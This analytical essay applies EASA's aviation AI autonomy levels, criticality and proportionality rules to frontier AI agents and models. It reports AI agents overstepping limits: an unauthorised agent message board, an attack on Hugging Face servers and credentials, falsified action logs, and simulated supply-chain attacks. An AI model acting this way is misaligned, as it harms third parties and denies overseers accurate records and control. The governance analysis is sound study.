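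One argument for assigning levels by actual supervision is that the levels are meant to record how much authority a machine holds. If the user can't detect a bad action, the machine has final authority over it, regardless of what is written in the manual. A purely design-based rule would also reward a company for naming a supervisor who has no realistic chance of supervising. The shop's developer has no licence, no duty limits and perhaps no colleague beside her, so she lacks most of the safeguards that make the design-based rule tolerable in a cockpit.

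EASA's wording supports a position between these two. Its definitions of "directed" and "supervised" refer to a *capability* of the end user, which trials can measure. For Level 2, EASA already expects user trials on whether the system's representation matches the user's awareness. In September, EASA advised authorities to ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". An applicant who claims Level 2 for an agent could therefore have to show that representative users catch planted faults in runs as long as the product allows. If the users miss most of the faults, the claimed authority is at least doubtful, and EASA says to assume the higher level in doubtful cases. One inattentive customer wouldn't change the product's classification, but her employer would be accountable for how she works.

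EASA has not set a pass mark for such a trial. The right one presumably depends on how much harm a missed fault could do, but a catch rate of 13.6% would be hard to defend for any consequential task.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product that such rules would slow down, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument. A trial of what users catch would answer part of this objection, because a maker could not earn a lower level merely by adding prompts. The trial would favour the agent in the sealed container, whose user has one change to review, over one that interrupts its user four hundred times.

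## Whether autonomy belongs to the model or to its deployment

In every example so far, the AI level has described a deployment. The chat assistant at 1B and the agent left alone all weekend at Level 3 could run on the same model. But before most of a model's deployments exist, the company that trains it has to decide how to test it, who gets access and how closely to guard it. A level for the model itself would help with those decisions.

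Whether a model can have an autonomy level depends on how autonomy is defined, and researchers measure it in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, covers measures of how well an agent performs tasks, what role it takes and what role its user keeps. These measures can give different results for the same system. According to the survey, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but under EASA's table, a company that starts Claude Code from a script, with nobody at the keyboard and no alerts to a person, is already running a Level 3B system. EASA's level depends on whether an end user takes part, regardless of how well the agent works.

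### The deployment view

EASA's rules support an argument for placing autonomy in the deployment:

1. An AI level records which functions a system performs and how much authority its end user keeps.
2. A model has no end user and no allocated functions until somebody builds it into a system.
3. The builder can change both without changing the model.
4. The level therefore describes the system in use and not the model.

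Issue 02 fits this reading, since EASA writes there of classifying AI "applications" and "AI-based systems".

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, without reference to aviation. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. To show this, they give one model, with one set of tools on an ordinary computer, the same request each time and vary only the user's role. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

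| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | 1B or 2A |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | 2B |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | 2B or 3A |
| L4 | Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step | 3A |
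| L5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch everything off | 3A if an alert reaches the user, otherwise 3B |

The last column is an inference from EASA's definitions. Oddly, it implies that the user of the most autonomous agent in the table has about as much control as EASA's drone operator, who can do little except end the flight.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy. Other writers have adopted their five levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses them to measure autonomy and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

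One weakness of the deployment view is that it assumes the agent will stay in the role its designers chose. An L4 agent has to recognise which steps are consequential enough to need approval, and that ability comes largely from the model. Feng and colleagues list recognising these steps as an open problem, along with the possibility that a misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

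They also concede that the user's role sometimes makes little difference to the risk. Some AI companies treat the ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. If an L5 agent can do this, and an L4 agent can do it once its user clicks "approve", the two share this capability and are about equally risky, although their levels differ.

### The model view

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of mental work). They graded systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. They also added a separate scale of autonomy, which rises from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. On their account, greater capability makes the higher levels possible. A language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, for instance, while a personal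 assistant that works entirely by itself was not yet possible in 2023.

Morris and colleagues don't claim that capability settles the matter. Designers may prefer a lower level for safety, or because people want to learn or enjoy a task, and the same model may suit different levels in different places. A stronger conclusion about models needs further premises:

1. Capability limits how much a model can do well without help.
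2. People other than its developer can put the model into a new scaffold at little cost.
3. Some of them will give it as much autonomy as it can handle.
4. The highest level a model can sustain is therefore a better guide to its eventual use than the developer's own settings.

The premise about other people's scaffolds is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't withdraw a permission, require a classifier or close an account. A user might choose such a model to avoid guardrails. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, because it had run into guardrails on American models. Hugging Face was defending itself, but an attacker could make the same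 choice. The premise is weaker for a model that customers reach only through its developer's servers, where the developer can still refuse requests.

A new scaffold can also improve a model's performance. When METR evaluated GPT-4o in 2024, it reviewed around 150 of the agent's failures and judged that about half could plausibly be fixed by general improvements in training or scaffolding. In a small experiment, its staff manually removed one kind of error from ten failed attempts, and the agent then succeeded in four. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but a developer who tests a model in a single scaffold may still underestimate what others will get out of it.

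*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) argues that the levels of Morris and colleagues describe human choices about deployment, not a system's intrinsic capacity for self-direction. Time horizons have a similar limit, because they measure how much a system can accomplish once somebody has told it to act on its own.

A simpler objection to the model view is that a company can deploy a model at any level on EASA's scale, however badly the model performs. A poor model left unsupervised would be a poor Level 3B system, just as a drone with no operator is at 3B even if it often crashes. Capability limits only the levels at which a model is useful. Proponents of the model view therefore need a standard of acceptable performance to determine which level a model reaches, and EASA's definitions of the levels don't include one.

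### The relational view

Both views leave something out, so several recent frameworks use more than one measure. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written for use inside a large company, grades an agent's inherent abilities on one five-level scale and the autonomy the company allows it on another. The capability grade limits how much autonomy the company can allow. For example, a pattern-recognition model in the lowest grade can get only the lowest level of autonomy. Within that limit, the grade informs the company's decision but doesn't determine it.

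*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the levels from Feng and colleagues to describe how control is divided between person and agent, and a second scale to describe the agent's operational reach. It treats reversibility as part of reach. Requiring a person to approve a refund is part of the interaction design, but it doesn't determine whether the refund can be taken back, which depends on the refund itself.

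Put together, these ideas suggest that autonomy is a relation between a model's capability, its permissions and its environment:

1. What an agent can do without a person's approval depends on its skill, on what its scaffold allows and on what its surroundings let its actions affect.
2. A change in any one of these can alter the result while the other two stay the same.
3. A level therefore belongs to a particular combination and may lapse when part of it changes.

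The environment can matter as much as the permissions. The changes made by the online shop's weekend agent could reach customers only if the shop published its main code branch automatically. If a person had to release each version, the same agent with the same permissions would only have proposed changes.

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which treat autonomy as depending on an agent's deployment as well as its model. An outside body would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that it behaves at that level and no higher. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

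The drawback of this precision is that there are too many combinations. Developers add tools to coding agents constantly, and the makers replace the underlying models several times a year. An outside body would have to decide which changes matter, or most certificates would be out of date. A deeper objection is that capability and permission may not stay separate, because an agent skilled enough to get around its restrictions can obtain access that nobody granted.

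### One model in four scaffolds

Suppose a company puts one frontier model into a chat window, an agent that asks before each command, an agent with automatic approval and an agent that works alone overnight. Under EASA's rules, these would be roughly levels 1B, 2A, 2B and 3A. The model is the same in all four, so the differences in level must come from the scaffolds and the supervision.

If autonomy belongs to the model, all four should be treated like the overnight agent, because the person at the chat window could build one. That may be a sensible assumption for a company deciding whether to release the model's weights, but it describes the chat window poorly, because the model has no password to misuse there.

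Suppose the company replaces the model with a much weaker one and changes nothing else. The four levels stay the same, but the overnight agent returns a broken checkout page on Monday. The consequences are very different even though the authority hasn't changed, which is why EASA asks for evidence about the model as well as the level.

### Two models in one setting

The opposite test holds the setting fixed and changes the model. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and states that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

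If OpenAI gave both models the same tools and instructions, an assessor using EASA's table would assign them the same AI level, even though one overstepped its target nearly half the time and the other never did. A classification based only on functions and authority would not capture this difference.

Weaker skill can't explain Astra's better record. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on the model's ability to attack computer systems, found that Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges in one test suite, compared with 14% for Sol.

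Outside tests are less favorable to the newer model. In them, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people depend on, against the maintainers of open-source projects. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement omits these tests, although OpenAI describes them in the system card, its longer document on the model's testing.

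Both results can be true because the tests differed. A model may respect an explicitly named boundary in one kind of task and overstep an implied one in another. Sol's own rate also varied. It was 48% in OpenAI's test, but in July Axios reported a rate of 12.6% in cybersecurity evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute counted any attempt to reach the goal through an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Because the tests counted different things, no single figure gives the rate at which Sol exceeds its limits.

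Raw incident counts can also mislead. OpenAI has described another of the institute's evaluations, in which agents were supposed to attack only certain simulated networks but had live internet access. Two of the 19 incidents involved Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Those counts aren't enough to rank the models without the number of runs for each.

### Agents that exceeded their scaffold

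When OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI can attack software, the actual deployment differed from the intended one. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them set up or joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations.

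According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

This was designed as a sealed test whose results staff would read afterwards, much like the coding agent confined to a container. An assessor working from that design could have rated it as low as Level 1. In practice it was Level 3B, because the agents acted on other people's systems without human approval.

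There is good evidence that the deployment was at fault. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, built after the incident, of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's software and system prompt (standing instructions). So the software and prompt affected what the model attempted as well as what it could reach. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate after improving the monitoring with knowledge of the incident, and METR didn't assess the safeguards.

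People also had chances to intervene. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which is the kind of alert Level 3A relies on. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, but they didn't recognise what the alert meant, and the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

The model mattered too. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to one internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. That split doesn't show how much more likely the research model was to take part, since METR doesn't report how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. But OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. The agents also got past their restrictions through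 previously unknown flaws. A less capable model might have sought the same access without finding a way to get it.

The environment made the problem worse. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that one agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Still, most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board, and a few found it and declined to help.

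The relational view explains this mixture best, but the incident blurs its three-part division. OpenAI had set the permissions, and the agents enlarged them. "Permission" therefore needs two meanings, the access designers intend and the access an agent can actually obtain. EASA defines authority as an *ability* to decide without approval, which fits the second meaning, but applicants describe their systems by the access they intend.

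EASA could reply that the level was correct. Issue 02 of its guidance includes ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the problems it addresses, so an agent that escapes has failed on assurance, but its level hasn't changed. This argument works well for a landing system, whose unintended behaviour is usually a wrong number on the same display. But the Hugging Face agents acquired new powers and affected people with no connection to the test. An assessor of such an agent would need to know both the level its designers intended and the level it could reach if its restrictions failed.

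Oversight after the fact can fail in the same way. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified records of some of their own actions. METR saw only small trials of this and can't exclude subtler cases, partly because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material. An L5 observer can only read the log and press the off-switch, and so depends on the agent not altering the log.

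### The dilemma in EASA's "highest capability" rule

EASA assigns a system the highest level it reaches "considering its full capability." This rule gives poor results for frontier models, whichever way one applies it.

If EASA's scale is applied to the model, nearly every model is Level 3B. Anyone with access can write a scaffold that never asks for approval, so full autonomy is within the "full capability" of any model that can issue commands. Astra and Sol would share a level with models several years older and far less able, so the scale couldn't help a regulator decide which needs more scrutiny.

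When applied to deployments, the rule distinguishes well between them, but it can be used only after somebody has chosen the tools, users and supervision. The developer's largest decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, come earlier and may be irreversible.

Aviation largely avoids this problem because one applicant submits the model and the system around it together. EASA knows the purpose of a runway-finding network before anybody flies with it, and a manufacturer that wants to use the network to steer the aircraft has to apply again. Frontier models differ because many users build their own systems around them without asking anyone for approval.

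Deployments begin before release. OpenAI's ExploitGym run had permissions, an environment and staff who could stop it, so an assessor could have classified it. The same is true of agents that write code inside an AI company. Under the deployment reading, an assessor can therefore learn something about a model before its public release, because the developer is its first user. The reading doesn't cover what other people will do with the model later.

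Certificates like those Feng and colleagues propose could narrow that gap. A developer could have a model assessed in a few typical combinations and publish the highest level at which each behaves acceptably. This would be useful where the developer controls access and can refuse other combinations. With an open-weight model, a user can discard the certified combination within minutes.

Another approach treats autonomy as a property of the model but measures its degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues sketch, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. This measures the least human involvement the agent needs. Two models that both count as 3B under EASA's rule could differ clearly on this measure if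 one passed alone and the other needed constant advice.

This test is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since a smarter model will generally need less help. The result also depends on the tasks and the pass mark, and an agent can pass even if it exceeds its limits. The ExploitGym agents, for example, needed no human help to reach Hugging Face. A pre-release profile would also need to measure how often the model exceeds its instructions in several settings. The conflicting results for Astra and Sol show why one setting is not enough.

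An AI level is better assigned to a deployment, including one run for the developer's own tests, while the model needs a separate record of what it can do and how it behaves under pressure. This is less convenient than a single number, and it leaves open who should produce which evidence, since the developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting.

### Models and systems in the AI Act

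The EU's AI Act already makes this kind of division, regulating AI models and AI systems separately. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Most of the strict requirements for systems depend on intended purpose. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk because of what it is for, but the model behind it could write birthday cards in another product, where those requirements would not apply. Article 14's oversight duty also applies to the system, not to the model inside it.

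The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. These duties don't depend on the model having a particular use. EASA has no equivalent, because its guidance always bases the assurance level on the function of the system that contains the model.

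Even so, the Act attributes autonomy to both systems and models. It defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and an annex includes a model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the criteria, beyond the computing threshold, for designating it as a systemic risk. The scaffold normally supplies the tools, so the Act's assessment of a model already covers part of its likely deployment. The Act gives no scale for a model's autonomy, and the AI levels couldn't simply provide one, since any such model would be at 3B.

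The distinction may also miss the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. If that exclusion applies, the duties on general-purpose models didn't cover the research model. The rules for high-risk systems wouldn't obviously have covered it either, because an internal security test isn't among the uses they list.

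## How to rate criticality when a system has no fixed function

EASA's requirements depend on both the AI level and criticality. To rate criticality, an applicant needs to know what the system does and what happens when each of its functions goes wrong, which aviation engineers work out through *functional hazard assessment*. The method suits an aircraft or a single-purpose machine-learning component, but several of its steps don't work for a general-purpose agent.

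### Functional hazard assessment of an aircraft's brakes

Engineers do this assessment early in a project. In the development process that Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, they pass the system's functions to a safety assessment, which produces the criticality levels for its software and hardware. For the function of slowing an aircraft on the ground, the steps are roughly these:

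1. Engineers name the function by what it achieves, without mentioning brake discs or computers.
2. They list the ways it can fail. The aircraft might lose its braking, with or without a warning to the crew, or the brakes might come on when nobody wants them.
3. They combine each failure with the phases of operation in which it could occur.
4. They describe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, including anything the crew could still do.
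5. They grade that effect, and the grade sets the tolerated frequency and the assurance level.

| Failure | Phase | Effect | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking lost, no warning | Landing | The aircraft runs off the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Braking lost, crew warned | Landing | The crew choose a longer runway and call out the fire service | Hazardous |
| Braking lost, no warning | Taxiing | A slow collision with a vehicle or building | Major |
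| Braking lost, crew warned | Taxiing | The crew steer clear and ask for a tug | No safety effect |
| Brakes come on by themselves | Take-off, too late to stop | The aircraft can't get airborne and overruns | Catastrophic |

The same loss of braking can be Catastrophic or harmless, depending on where the aircraft is and what the crew know. Engineers first grade the effect without considering how likely the failure is. They then have to show that the design makes the failure rare enough.

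The method also works when a neural network performs the function. Werner and colleagues apply their framework to airborne collision avoidance, where a system called ACAS X tells pilots how to stay clear of another aircraft. Its precalculated data are hard to fit on certified hardware, so researchers have used neural networks to compress them. The compression loses some accuracy, which a hybrid design called Safety Net corrects for. An engineer assessing the function could list missing, unnecessary and wrong advice as failures. Wrong advice might send a pilot towards the other aircraft, so the grade would be severe even though the system only advises.

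### The same steps on a general-purpose agent

A company could complete the assessment for the single job of repairing the online shop's checkout. The function is to change the payment code so that each customer pays once. The agent might leave the fault in place, introduce a new one or damage something unrelated, and the effect would depend on whether it was working on a copy of the shop or the live one.

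A company would need its own severity grades, because on aviation's scale a failure that charged every customer twice would be rated as having no safety effect. The scale also has no grade above Catastrophic for a harm that could kill far more people than an aircraft carries.

The maker will find it harder to assess the whole product, which does whatever its user asks. A broad function such as "answer questions" has no single grade, because a wrong answer about a film's release date is harmless, while one about a drug dose could kill someone. If the maker took the worst case for each broad function, it would rate nearly all of them Catastrophic. Narrow functions are easier to grade, but users invent new ones every day, so the maker could never finish the list.

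The third step also needs a bounded set of conditions. Werner and colleagues propose a table that defines the operational domain, and they want developers to describe scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions. For collision avoidance, the table can give a minimum and maximum for quantities such as the altitude difference and each aircraft's rate of climb. A written request has no comparable ranges. A developer could declare that its agent works in English and on certain operating systems, but those limits wouldn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

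Misuse doesn't fit the second step. Suppose somebody asks a chat assistant how to make a poison and gets a clear, correct answer. The assistant has performed its function as described, so an engineer looking for failures has none to record.

Aviation has the same gap and deals with it through security measures. A hijacker can use a working airliner as a weapon, yet manufacturers don't give the autopilot a higher assurance level for that reason. Instead, airports screen passengers, airlines lock cockpit doors and authorities vet crews. EASA's September paper advises authorities to ask how an organisation will detect and manage misuse after deployment, but leaves open how misuse should affect criticality.

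Treating refusal as a function brings some misuse back into the method. An engineer can grade the consequence if "refuse to help with weapons" fails, and a system has far fewer safeguards to grade than its users have requests. But a person trying to defeat a safeguard can rephrase a request until one version works, so the failure rate depends on that person's persistence and skill. The grade is also uncertain, because it depends on how much the model's answer would help.

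### Where EASA draws its boundary

EASA avoids most of these problems by limiting the kinds of AI it covers. Issue 02 applies only to machine learning, including deep learning. It classes large language models as *hybrid AI*, the category for combinations of techniques, which it leaves to later issues. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025), the rulemaking proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and also leaves generative AI for later.

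The June 2026 draft of Issue 03 reportedly goes further by allowing language models, within limits on criticality, while excluding artificial general intelligence. Both points come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post that covers only the opening chapters of the 239-page document, and EASA's announcement of the draft mentions neither. Ryan reports that EASA's September conference included a session on research into language models, which indirectly supports the first point. The exclusion of general AI has no support outside the blog post, though it would be consistent with EASA's method.

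According to the blog post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so it aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". Engineers can't trace an output back to a written rule, but they can show that it occurred inside the declared operational domain, and EASA treats that as a proxy for traceability. A general assistant has no declared domain and so lacks this proxy, which would put it outside the scope even if nobody called it general intelligence.

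Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference, has a narrower function. Ryan describes it as a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Whatever technology it uses, an assessor could list its possible failures, such as leaving out a suitable airport or presenting an unsafe option as the best one.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the criticality limits for language models strict but doesn't state them. Issue 02 already allows machine learning on aircraft only up to DAL C. If the limit for language models is tighter, manufacturers could use them only where a failure would be Minor or have no safety effect.

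### Information that contributes to severe harm

Criticality matters most where the AI level is low. A chat assistant without tools is Level 1B because the person decides and acts. An agent that sorts holiday photographs overnight, with nobody watching and no alerts, is Level 3B. A regulator that ranked the two by autonomy alone would examine the photograph sorter more closely, even though the assistant might do more harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

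EASA doesn't rank systems by autonomy alone, so it would still treat collision avoidance advice as critical. But a chat assistant may rate low on both of EASA's measures, autonomy and the severity of failures. It has little authority, and if its maker intends it for homework and recipes, the failures an assessor would list are mild. That list would leave out the severe harm the assistant could cause by correctly answering someone who misuses the answer.

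How critical an answer is depends on *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the sources they already have. A correct answer adds little if the same information is in a textbook, but it may add much more if it solves a problem that had stopped a skilled team.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, supports the concern. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and calling a model dangerous can make it sound impressive. But the admission also invites regulation, which gives it some weight.

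The randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 points the other way. They tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant difference on the main endpoint among 153 participants. A randomised trial is better evidence than a developer's judgement because researchers assign the AI at random and measure what people achieve in a laboratory instead of how good the model's answers look.

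But a trial of that size can miss a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one novice in twenty would complete a difficult task without AI. With 153 participants in two equal groups, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit only if AI raised the success rate to about one in five, a fourfold improvement.

The two findings are compatible, since they concern different people and different models. Novices may fail because they lack practice at the bench, which written advice can't easily supply. A well-resourced group already has trained staff and equipment, so it may be able to use a good answer straight away. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a mid-2025 chat assistant would turn a beginner into a weapons maker, but it provides little evidence about a state laboratory using Mythos 5.

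Anthropic's statement also refers to the model without safeguards, whereas its customers use a protected product. The statement is still relevant to severity. Engineers grade the loss of braking by assuming the brakes have failed, and count backups when they estimate how often that will happen. Assessors can likewise grade the harm from a chat assistant as if its safeguard had failed, then ask how reliable the safeguard is. On that basis, the evidence supports a severe grade for the most capable models, though it is very uncertain how often anyone could bring about the harm.

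### Three substitutes for a list of functions

A regulator could rate a general-purpose system by its *worst credible outcome*, the most serious harm it could plausibly help cause. This method accounts for misuse, and a developer can apply it before release, without knowing what users will ask for. It also resembles the capability thresholds some AI developers set for themselves. Deciding what counts as credible is difficult because almost any source of knowledge could in theory contribute to a terrible outcome. The rating therefore has to depend on uplift, meaning how much the system adds to what people could already do, and the evidence on uplift is thin. The method also gives the same rating to every product built on a model, even products with low-risk uses.

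Another approach is to rate the criticality of each use. An assessor would consider the checkout repair, the drug-dose calculator and the birthday cards separately, and functional hazard assessment would work reasonably well on each. EASA's September paper tends toward this approach for tools, since the same software may or may not need qualification, depending on who checks its output.

European AI law also relies on intended purpose. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance clarifies the role of intended purpose, human involvement and agentic systems in deciding what is high-risk. The draft was open for consultation until 23 June.

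Rating each use separately misses undeclared uses, including malicious ones such as planning a poisoning. It can also miss harm that adds up across many deployments. If ten thousand shops use the same model and an update makes it mishandle refunds, each shop may rate its own failure as minor even though all of them fail on the same day.

A *limit on permitted uses* would replace the open-ended list with a short one. The company would state the few things the system may do and block everything else, so an assessor could examine each permitted use. Forbidding only certain uses, such as medical advice, would work less well because the list of remaining uses would still have no end. EASA asks applicants what a system should not be used for, and Daedalean's landing system is similarly limited to daylight and clear weather.

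The limit works only to the extent that it is enforced. Pilots are trained to follow an aircraft's limitations and can lose their licence for ignoring them, whereas a chat assistant's user may never have read the terms of service. A technical block is stronger, but the model still has the blocked abilities, and a user who gets past the block can use them.

The table applies the three methods to products built on one model, assuming the model could give serious help with a weapon. The ratings are inferences from the methods, and no regulator has issued them.

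| Product | Worst credible outcome | Criticality of each use | Limit on permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working on a copy of the shop's code | Severe | Low | Low, if it can't take on other work |
| Same agent with the live payment password | Severe | Higher, since customers could lose money | Lower if the limit excludes refunds and deletions |
| Public chat assistant | Severe | Varies from one request to the next | Not possible to rate until the company restricts it |

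Rating by worst outcome gives the first two products the same rating, although one is clearly safer to leave running over a weekend. Rating by use separates them but gives no single rating to the chat assistant, the product a malicious stranger is most likely to open.

A regulator could therefore use the worst credible outcome to decide how strong the safeguards around the model must be, and the criticality of each use to decide how much evidence a particular deployment needs. Limiting the permitted uses would keep the second assessment manageable. This arrangement works only if somebody controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can act on only one of the three ratings, the worst credible outcome, by deciding beforehand whether to publish the weights.

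## Whether AI levels could decide how much assurance a frontier model needs

Regulators cannot examine every AI product with equal care, so a proportionality rule bases the evidence and controls they require on some measure of a system's risk. EASA calls proportionality a cornerstone of its approach and uses AI level and criticality together. Criticality is hard to rate for a system with no fixed function, so it would be convenient if the AI level could determine most of the assurance a frontier model needs. Lawmakers and AI companies already use other measures, and the levels are worth adopting only if they improve on those in some respect.

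### What a proportionality rule has to do

A good rule places the heaviest demands, on the whole, on the systems that could do the most harm. Somebody other than the maker must be able to measure the quantity the rule uses, and a company should not be able to lower its score without reducing the danger. The rule also has to apply before anyone makes a decision that is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

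A developer can game a rule without acting in bad faith. If a law covered only agents that run for more than an hour, a developer could have its agent stop after 59 minutes and restart from its notes, which would avoid the paperwork without changing the risk.

These requirements conflict because the best evidence about risk, such as how often an agent goes wrong in daily use, becomes available after release, whereas a developer knows its training budget before training starts. Aviation mostly avoids this conflict because the applicant declares the system's function at the outset.

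### Training compute and revenue

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A computing cluster performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would pass the EU threshold after about twelve days and the Illinois threshold after about four months. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028.

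Compute is easy to measure, and a developer has to budget for it in advance, so a compute rule can apply before a model exists. Such a rule is also fairly hard to evade. Illinois lawmakers count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting one large training effort into several small ones. A developer might still train a smaller model from scratch on a larger model's outputs, and the Illinois text doesn't clearly count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one.

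Compute is only a loose guide to risk, however, because a model has the same compute figure in every deployment, and that figure excludes the operations that thousands of agents use while they work. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less meaningful. Under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and it can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

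A compute threshold may become less useful for sorting models within a few years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the projection is right, the Illinois threshold will do very little to help regulators decide which of those 200 models to examine first.

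Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer," which must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York use the same compute and revenue figures, though New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs.

Revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford an audit than of whether it needs one. A start-up with rich investors could train a model above the compute threshold and publish the weights before it had sold anything. It would have to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual independent audit, which the Illinois General Assembly requires only of large developers, and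 by the time its revenue grew enough for those requirements to apply, nobody could recall the weights.

### Capability thresholds

The Illinois law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers most heavily. How much those companies then do depends on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Each large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law lets developers write their own.

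OpenAI and Anthropic already have capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rated a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, with tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

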